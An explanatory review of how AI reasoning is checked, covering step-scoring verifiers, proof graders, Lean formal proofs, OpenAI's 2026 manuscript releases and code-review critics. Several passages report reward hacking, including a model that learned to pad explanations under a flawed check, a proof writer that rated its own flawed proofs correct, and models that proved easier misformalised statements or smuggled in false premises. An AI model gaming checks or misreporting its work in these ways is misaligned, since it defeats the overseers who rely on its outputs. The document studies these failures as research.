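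This label estimates the chance that a particular model will reach the right answer from that point, not whether the step is valid. A valid step might begin a difficult argument that the model completes in only 2 of 16 attempts, giving a label of 0.125. Another step might contain an arithmetic slip that the model corrects in 12 of 16 attempts, giving a label of 0.75. A verifier trained on these labels would learn to score the step with the slip higher. Tyrion's "2 days in a day" would probably score well too, because the calculation it leads to is correct. The same steps would get different labels if a stronger model finished the solutions.

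The cruder version can even get worse with more attempts. If a model recovers from an invalid step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and the step passes, is 57%. With 16 attempts, it is 81%.

So a model that scores steps may never have learned from a judgement of a step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) likewise uses "process reward model" for a type of model, whatever kind of label it learned from. Labels from repeated attempts score each step by whether attempts continued from it reach the known answer, so they require both a known answer and an easy way to restart from any point. A pension reform, for example, doesn't meet the second requirement, because the agency can't run its last eight years 16 times.

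*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes two further directions. It is often unclear whether a single action by an AI agent was correct, so researchers estimate the action's value from the eventual outcome. Kamoi and colleagues (2026) instead train step checkers on labels from formal verification tools. These labels record whether a step is valid, but they are available only for steps that can be translated into a formal language.

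### Harder problems and stronger solvers

A verifier that does well on MATH-500 can do worse on other problems. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) multiplied a process reward model's step scores for each solution and compared the product with whether the final answer was correct. These products separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well on MATH-500, but much less well on olympiad problems and on DAPO-MATH-17k, another difficult collection, where many correct solutions got low scores.

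The verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested also rejected correct solutions more often as the problems got harder. The case studies suggest that this happens because a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so it rejects a correct solution when its own is wrong.

Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many errors the verifiers caught. The strength of the solver mattered more. The fall from 68% to 17% that Gupta and Joshi cite occurred when one verifier in this study, Qwen2.5-72B, checked mathematics from the much stronger Qwen3-32B instead of the small Llama-3.1-8B. Weak solvers tend to produce contradictions, which are easy to spot, but a strong solver that omits a case early on will often reason consistently from there to a wrong answer.

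A more capable verifier helped mostly on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o was barely better than a 7-billion-parameter model at filtering a strong solver's answers. Filtering helped weaker solvers more. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering cut the gap between a 9-billion-parameter model and the 27-billion-parameter model from the same family from 10.3 points to 2.5.

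The 65% figure is probably out of date, because newer models can solve many of the problems that were hard for these models. The underlying difficulty could return whenever the solver is at least as capable as its checker, which is also when people would most like to stop checking the work themselves.

### Verifiers that run code

A short program could list all 30 sequences in the Alice and Bob problem and find the ten that work. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that can write and run such programs. The verifier checks each solution in two directions. The forward check breaks the solution into small steps and tests whether each follows from the one before. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether the solution meets every condition in the problem, which can expose a neat argument that answers a slightly different question.

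To train it, the researchers had a language model write checks of this kind and kept 15,000 in which the verdict matched the answer key. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate these checks, then trained it further on 50,000 more examples, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

When choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the trained verifier picked a correct one 79.0% of the time. The best step-scoring model did so 70.2% of the time, and Math-Shepherd 66.6%. These figures aren't comparable with Lightman's 78.2%, because a different solver wrote the solutions. On primary-school problems, the trained verifier scored slightly lower than the best step-scoring model, at 93.3% against 95.4%. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition, it got 16 of 30 problems right and the step-scoring model got 14, a difference too small to mean much.

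Part of the gain came from the underlying model. A reasoning model of the same size and family, without the special training, reached 72.4% on MATH-500. A version of the verifier built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 60.6%, compared with 45.2% for a Llama model of that size without that training.

This training used no human step labels and rewarded only the verdict. The verifier could therefore earn full reward for rejecting a wrong solution because of an imagined error in step three, even if it missed the real error in step seven. This is Uesato's trace error in the verifier's own reasoning. Choosing the best of 128 solutions doesn't test for such errors either, because the test records only whether the chosen solution's answer was right. These errors matter if a person will use the verifier's comments to correct the work.

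### Training a solver on step scores

Agrawal and colleagues report what happens when a solver trains directly on combined step scores: the scores rise while the share of correct answers stays flat. An answer key is harder to exploit but often gives the solver nothing to learn from. When every attempt at a problem gets the same result, none scores above the group's average and the reward has no effect. With a chance p of success on each of G attempts, the probability of this is

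p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a solver gets a problem right 2% of the time, eight attempts will all fail in 85% of cases and give no signal. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 79.2% of the DAPO problems. After one pass through the training data, it still failed every attempt on 77.5%.

VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, uses the answer key when some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, and uses step scores only when all attempts fail. In that case, it credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards, relative to the group average. Agrawal and colleagues report that this raised average accuracy on six sets of problems by about 20% for a small model and 12% for a larger one. They also prove that a solver gains nothing from a trick that raises all these sums by the same amount. The proof doesn't cover a trick that adds a little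 to every step's score, because that would raise the sums for early steps in long solutions the most.

### An exact checker and its flawed copies

To measure the harm a flawed step checker does, researchers need to know the true quality of every piece of reasoning, which they rarely do. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can compute that quality. The task is about access rules rather than mathematics. A policy allows or blocks an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the program can find every minimal set of features that determines a decision regardless of the other features' values.

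A model states the decision and cites the features that explain it. The exact check combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to a minimal set, with recall, the share of a minimal set that the model cited:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Excess length and a wrong decision each lower the score slightly. If three features settle the decision and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the score is 0.55.

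The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact check, then repeated the training with each of several flawed copies of that check. They used the exact check to score every trained model on policies it hadn't seen in training. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Check used in training | True score afterwards |
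|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact, but missing one of the policy's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Looks only at the decision | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |

Training on the exact check raised the true score to 0.871 on average. In the first of two runs that trained on the check with no penalty for irrelevant features, the score from that check ended at 0.940, but the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Training on a process check that left out one condition therefore made the reasoning worse. An expert who writes down what makes an argument sound could easily leave out a condition too, and graders that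 follow written rubrics have the same weakness.

The missing rule did no such harm, although dropping the most important one would change about 10% of the policy's decisions. Arunkumar and colleagues explain the difference by how often a check prefers the worse of two explanations, which they call selection error. Training depends mostly on which attempts rank above others, and the copy with a missing rule got the levels wrong but the order nearly right. The copy that ignored padding preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. In the original experiment, the loss in true score was roughly

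loss ≈ β × selection error × share of training steps with a signal

where β was 1.81 for checks that overrate explanations and 0.77 for checks that underrate them. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal on 60% of steps, the predicted loss is 0.22 for a check that overrates and 0.09 for one that underrates.

The effect was smaller in a second implementation. Ignoring padding did harm in all ten further runs, clearly in seven, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The researchers tested several explanations for the gap, but none accounted for it. A developer could use selection error to rank candidate checks before training, but shouldn't rely on the formula to predict the size of the loss.

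The language-model judge is the most encouraging result for the argument that models can take over process checking, because training with it worked about as well as training with the exact check. However, this was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited. The program still determined which features mattered by going through every possible case, and nobody can write such a program for a medical diagnosis.

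The run that rewarded only correct decisions provides limited evidence about outcomes. The reward gave no training signal in 137 of 150 steps because the model already got nearly every decision right, so all its attempts scored the same. The final score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score. The result shows that rewarding right answers can't improve the reasons once all the answers are right. It has no bearing on outcomes that take a long time to become known, because a program could check these decisions immediately.

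Even an exact check depends on somebody's choice of formula. When the researchers tested their models on real public access policies, the model that had learned to pad its answers cited nearly every feature and tied for the lowest precision. It also got the highest overall score, 0.779, though the differences between the models were within the margin of error. The program computed precision and recall correctly, but the overall score also depended on how heavily a person had chosen to penalize irrelevant reasons.

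## Grading whole proofs, from olympiad problems to research

A problem that asks for a proof usually has no final answer to look up, because its statement already gives the conclusion and all the credit is for the argument. Many of the labels used to train models to check single steps came from answer keys, so developers who want a model to grade proofs need another source of labels. A proof must also be complete, and a grader can find every line reasonable yet overlook a missing case. Process checking should still be most valuable in mathematics, because a valid proof establishes its theorem without waiting for events to confirm it.

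### A grader trained on experts' marks

Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describe a verifier that grades proofs without seeing a reference solution (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). They collected 17,503 problems from a website for competition mathematics and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. Under the verifier's instructions, a proof also can't score 1 if it relies on a published result without proving it.

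The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes down the faults it finds and gives a score. In training, it earned

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

provided its response followed a fixed format. If the expert gave 0.5, a verifier that also gives 0.5 earns the full reward of 1, and one that gives 0 or 1 earns 0.5.

This reward, like the one that trained the code-running verifier AgentV-RL, doesn't depend on the faults the verifier lists, so a correct score earns full reward even if every fault is imaginary. The researchers therefore had experts grade the critiques too, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults existed and justified the score. They trained a second model, the "meta-verifier", on these grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct score backed by invented faults earned little or nothing.

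On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained equally accurate. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to raise those ratings. Part of the rise could therefore come from critiques that the meta-verifier rates more highly than an expert would.

The team then used the verifier as a reward model for a proof writer. When the writer had to produce a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers gave it a reason to admit them:

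reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-critique

The verifier supplies the proof score and the quality of the self-critique, and accuracy is again 1 minus the distance between the writer's score and the verifier's. A writer with a worthless proof earns nothing by claiming that it is perfect, but up to 0.24 by describing its faults accurately. If the verifier scores the proof 0.5, an honest assessment earns the writer up to 0.62, while claiming perfection earns at most 0.50. Only a passing proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Because all of these terms depend on the verifier, if it misses a flaw, the highest reward goes to the flawed proof with a self-assessment that rates it as flawless.

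As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. The team gradually automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of a new proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier judges several times whether the fault is real, and a majority has to confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed critiques agree on the lowest score that any critique gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
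4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a 1. Proofs that fit neither case go to experts or out of the dataset.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Like Leike's approach to software bugs, it relies on confirming specific faults, which can't rule out others. If the verifier consistently misses a certain kind of gap, more critiques won't help, and a proof with that gap enters the training data as correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels aligned well with experts' judgement in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement.

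The finished system took several tests, and experts graded only some of them.

| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025, 6 problems | Experts | 5 solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, 6 problems | Experts | 4 solved, partial credit on a fifth |
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate contest, 12 problems | Experts | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |
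| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | DeepSeek's experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | Its own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five fields |
| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | Its own verifier | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs |

The results from DeepSeek's own verifier are much weaker evidence. DeepSeek trained its writer to satisfy that verifier, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training, so the comparison favours DeepSeek even if the verifier grades all three by the same standard.

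The expert-graded results are impressive, and they also test the verifier, because the system used it to find the proofs that the experts read. For each contest problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques before it revised anything. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64. On the other problems, the model typically identified the real faults in its own work. The verifier's verdicts therefore mostly matched the experts' on these 24 problems, but few users could run this much computation for everyday grading.

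### General models against expert graders

Most people who grade proofs with a model give instructions to a general-purpose one rather than train one for the purpose. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such judges on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them. All the experts had at least taken doctoral-level courses in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Where possible, two experts marked the proofs of each problem independently and a third settled disagreements. The experts used six marks from 0 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass.

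| Grader | Share of all proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', but only because two kinds of error partly cancelled out. Among 1,000 such proofs, the experts would fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 would pass about 128 of those and fail about 83 of the 677 good ones. Its overall pass rate would be within five points of the experts', but about 18% of the proofs it passed would be flawed. Comparing only pass rates would therefore make the model seem a more reliable grader than it is.

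The judges' errors varied by subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama 4 Maverick's marks averaged 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 lower than the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because specialists accept the omission of routine steps, while the models penalise it. A single correction for leniency would therefore make the marks less accurate in some subjects.

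Two of the most lenient judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, also tended to give higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlation was weak, at about 0.16, but a model trained against such a judge could learn to exploit it.

Clearer instructions helped little. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that told it to penalise advanced theorems used without proof. The experts had marked to the ordinary rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one should have agreed with them less, but its correlation with their marks barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. The judges were still lenient when they had to answer only pass or fail. The researchers conclude that better graders will need further training, like the training DeepSeek's verifier received.

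Newer models have superseded all seven judges. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol and then Astra, DeepSeek from V3 to V4, and Google from Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro. The 38% figure may therefore be too pessimistic for the best current model.

Some evidence on newer graders comes from Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), who evaluated 20 models in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, each meant to lower the score by a certain number of points. Two annotators marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. To measure agreement, the study uses a form of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of six points counts 36 times as much as a gap of one.

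The annotators' agreement score with each other was 0.76. They gave the same mark in 58% of cases and came within a point in 85%. No model reached 0.70, which a guide to automated scoring in education treats as the minimum, even with a reference solution and an official marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53. Among four models that the researchers examined in more detail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best with the aids, at 0.66, and marked slightly too harshly. Kimi K2.5 gave over two points too many on average and reached only 0.28, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.64 with the same aids, grading instructions and sampling method.

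The study used 48 solutions to only six problems, so chance could explain the gap between 0.66 and 0.76, though it is less likely to explain the drop to 0.53. The annotators also belonged to the research team, so they may have agreed more than outside graders would. The detailed comparison doesn't include GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra, so the study doesn't show how well the strongest current systems grade.

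The team's most useful result for the wider question came from training graders on 200 solutions with machine-planted errors. Given a reference solution and marking scheme, a 9-billion-parameter model improved from 0.02 to 0.35 and a 27-billion-parameter model from 0.36 to 0.47. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the smaller model moved from 0.06 to 0.07 and the larger from −0.11 to 0.06. The models learned a good deal from the labels about comparing a proof with a correct one, but almost nothing about judging a proof alone. DeepSeek's results suggest that a model can learn this harder skill, but DeepSeek used far more training.

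### Many readings, and errors that experts miss

A simple way to get more from a grader is to have it read each proof several times, but the benefit depends heavily on how the readings are combined. Suppose the grader has a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw on each independent reading. Seven readings will catch the flaw 92% of the time if one objection is enough to reject the proof, but only 13% of the time if a majority must object.

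Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found this pattern in practice. Majority voting hardly improved a model's grading of olympiad proofs, whereas rejecting any proof that drew an objection improved it steadily. Their best version first reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first fault. On 1,000 human-graded proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

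The rule itself causes that fall. If each reading wrongly objects to a sound proof 5% of the time, seven readings will reject 30% of sound proofs. DeepSeek's check on critiques addresses this problem by discarding imaginary objections before they count. However, DeepSeek used majority votes for the tests that its own verifier graded, and such votes tend to let through any flaw that a single reading usually misses.

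Huang, Tang and their co-authors then looked at proofs that human graders had marked correct but the models had rejected. They examined ten that Gemini 3 Pro had rejected and found a critical error in eight. Of 20 that GPT-5 had rejected, 9 contained a critical error and 9 had minor errors, while the model's objections to the other 2 were nonsense. For a small Qwen model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The researchers made these judgements themselves, on few cases, but the result suggests that a strong model can already find errors that trained markers miss.

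Experts' marks are therefore an imperfect standard, but correcting them would not make the lenient judges in QEDBench look better. If experts there also passed some flawed proofs, a judge that passed the same proofs was marked correct, so its true rate of false acceptance could be higher than the measured one. A strong model may be most useful as a second reader, with a person investigating its objections and not taking its approval as final.

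### Problems whose solutions nobody had published

Contest graders have a marking scheme because somebody solved the problem before setting it. Ospanov and colleagues note that peer reviewers of new theorems can't rely on this. The First Proof project tried to test AI on research mathematics while still giving graders known solutions to work from. Its organisers, leading mathematicians, chose ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published, so that no model could have seen the answers.

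The mathematicians who posed the first ten questions checked the public models' answers themselves. The models failed on nearly all the questions, according to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026), which sorts the mathematicians' reports into four kinds of failure. Some proofs cited papers or lemmas that don't exist. Another solved an easier problem similar to the one set. In a geometry problem, a model showed that it could smooth a surface near every corner but never checked that the local changes fitted together. The mathematician who posed the problem warned that such a proof looks complete.

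The remaining kind, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call "premise smuggling", is especially hard to detect. Fields medalist Martin Hairer asked whether two ways of assigning probabilities to random fields are equivalent. A model answered yes, starting from a claim presented as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, which was the point of the question, but every later step followed correctly from it. A step checker that takes earlier lines as given would pass every line of such a proof except the false premise.

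Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a simple detector that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and uses a model to check whether the claim needed support. They tried it on eight new proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, each of which had a serious unsupported premise. Everything it flagged was a real problem, but it found problems in only four of the proofs. In most of the others, Gemini had applied a real theorem where its conditions didn't hold, without using a telltale phrase. The sample is tiny, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model. Still, the result shows that looking up citations isn't enough, because a theorem can exist and be correctly quoted without applying to the case.

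AI companies tried the first ten problems too. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI itself first claimed six likely solutions from an unreleased model and then withdrew one, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, later estimated that AI had solved about six to eight of the problems. Her estimate presumably includes the companies' attempts, which nobody had formally graded.

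For the second round, in June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' answers to ten new problems. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that seven of the problems got at least one passing solution. That count combines all four systems, so each may have solved fewer. A few solutions were flawless, some needed minor revisions and others failed. One impressed the referees with a strategy different from the human one.

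This is the best evidence so far of how well AI can prove research results, because outside experts graded the proofs and could consult known answers. It is much weaker evidence of how well AI can check such proofs, because people did the grading. Hairer told Johnson that the systems don't always get it right and that "it's actually quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right". The project needed three mathematicians per problem even though each problem had already been solved, and checking a proof of an unsolved problem would be harder.

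### What a proof checker settles

Formal proof checking avoids much of this effort. Somebody first writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, such as Lean, now the best known. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. Confident wording and elegant typesetting do not affect the result. Hairer's model could not have passed off its false premise as a fundamental result, because Lean requires a proof of any such premise.

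A proof author can still add an unproved claim as an extra axiom or leave a placeholder where a proof should be. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reader can find these shortcuts mechanically. It is much harder to check that the formal statement means what people think it means.

Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsolved, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone states it in Lean but mistakenly defines "prime" so that every odd number qualifies, including 1. The theorem then has a one-line proof, because any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1. Lean's kernel would rightly accept the proof, and the theorem's statement would look correct. Only someone who read the definition of "prime" and knew what it should be would find the mistake.

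In 2022, a reader noticed such an error in one of OpenAI's formal algebra exercises, where a line that should have defined a function g gave its formula to another function, f. Polu (2022) acknowledged that the typo made the exercise much easier than the original, though the proof was valid for the statement as written. Student contractors had written the formal statements, and he added that this wasn't the first such mistake. A model trained to satisfy a proof checker can't use persuasive writing to get an invalid proof accepted, but it can be rewarded for proving a statement that is easier than the one its developers intended.

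OpenAI used Lean for research results in August 2026. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, helped people prepare the manuscripts, and translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts. Lean's kernel checks the proofs independently, but because the model did the translation, outside specialists have reason to examine the formal statements. Examining them takes less time than refereeing nearly 250 pages of argument, although some of the results concern objects whose definitions take many pages in Lean.

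A certificate also doesn't show who had the ideas first. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting of the ten results used ideas from recent mathematical papers without properly citing them. A certificate doesn't show how the results were selected, either. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had paid for its model to attempt without success.

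### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each group needed three mathematicians, as each problem in First Proof's second round did, checking them all at once would require more than 1,100 people.

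About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that some of the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reported on 7 October. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's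 statement that an internal audit found the sign error, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

The 17 withdrawn or revised papers make up 2.4% of the release, but this is not an estimate of the error rate because it counts only problems that people found and reported, mostly in the first few days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that Lean has not checked. A proof checker catches errors such as a wrong sign, which a tired referee can miss.

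Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, tried using a current model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a referee by asking it about one of the headline results. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays her account that the model called the result a serious hallucination, unfit to cite or submit without a full expert audit. The model may be right, or it may have rejected a correct result because it seemed too good to be true. Lee can't tell which without a proof checker or an expert, so the model's verdict didn't reduce the checking needed.

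Formalising the remaining results would reduce the uncertainty, and doing so may be getting faster. Mint reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took 88 hours to find an earlier claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. If that ratio is typical, developers could soon require a formal proof before releasing a result. Experts would then spend less time looking for sign errors and more time checking the statements.

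They would also still need to understand the proofs. Lee described a colleague who found a manuscript on one of his favourite problems and couldn't follow it. He said he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him, Infobae reports. Another mathematician found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before. A proof checker doesn't test whether an argument is clear, but mathematicians read proofs partly for methods they can use elsewhere.

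*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compared correct proofs from several models on qualities such as brevity and simplicity, most of which were only weakly related to a model's accuracy. To measure brevity, the researchers had a strong model shorten each proof as far as it could without changing the logic. By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were 3.5 times longer than necessary on average. A machine can perform this process check, but the researchers point out that readers want different things. A specialist may prefer a compressed argument that a student could not follow.

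Whether a theorem matters is a separate question from whether its proof is correct. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some problems in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what specialists believed, that they suspected the model had posed them itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI. Williams gave Johnson the example of a geologist who asks for the average colour of a rock on Earth. The question has an answer, and a machine might verify it, but it probably isn't worth asking.

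Experts can offer an opinion on a result's importance now, but the evidence comes later, from what other mathematicians do with it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. By August, the company could list five papers by other researchers that followed from that work. Most theorems go unused for much longer, and many are never used.

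## Reviewing code with tests, critics and human maintainers

Anyone can run a program and see within seconds part of whether it works. Programmers write tests, which run new code and compare its results with the expected ones. In most teams, a colleague also reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. The reviewer looks for bugs the tests miss and for working code that will be hard to change later. Formal proof checking can settle whether a program meets a specification, but few teams write the precise specification it requires. Tests and reviewers therefore do most of the checking, and models have begun to do much of the reviewing.

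### Critics trained on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to train a model to review code, a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT. The main difficulty was getting labels, because a person reading a critique of unfamiliar code may not know whether it is right or what it leaves out. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

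The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ranking, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to compare them with.

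In one of the study's examples, a function is meant to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checks only whether the file's path begins with "/safedir", so a file in "/safedir2" would also get through. CriticGPT pointed out the mistake and suggested a safer check.

CriticGPT competed with contractors who had a median of five years' experience in Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code. On planted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the model's critiques 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They are sure that some people could beat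 the model, and outperforming OpenAI's paid reviewers is a lower standard than outperforming the best available expert.

In another arrangement, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The table compares the three kinds of reviewer on bugs that people had already found in code written by ChatGPT.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
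|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The contractors often deleted comments but less often added any, so they contributed more by filtering the model's findings than by making their own. Raising the system's adjustable bonus for each extra comment makes the critic more thorough but also makes it invent more faults. At any setting of this bonus, a person working with the critic could find as many problems as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms.

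The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second person gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first covers only answers the critic had flagged, and reading a critique may itself make a rater harsher.

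CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code, while serious bugs in real products often spread across many files. A contractor can plant a security hole and record the answer, but planting a design that will prove awkward in three years is much harder, because nobody knows yet which changes the product will need.

### Review bots at work

Automated review is now routine in some large companies. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at Microsoft, conducted in July and August 2026, and interviews with 24 others. Of those surveyed, 93% had seen an AI bot comment on changes they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI in their own reviews. The table shows the share who encountered each problem with AI comments at least half the time.

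| Problem | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The comments missed important issues | 54% |
| They were too long or complicated | 53% |
| The author of the change didn't engage with them | 45% |
| They raised trivial points | 42% |
| They were inaccurate | 35% |
| They were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

These are impressions, not measured error rates, and only 9% of the people invited took part. The figure for missed issues may be too low, because developers can report only the omissions they noticed. But 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse. This fits the CriticGPT result that a critic with many false alarms can still help someone who checks its comments. Of the developers surveyed, 89% said they had checked whether an AI comment was valid or relevant. One interviewee said that without this check, somebody may change the code to satisfy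 a comment that looks plausible but makes no sense, and introduce a problem.

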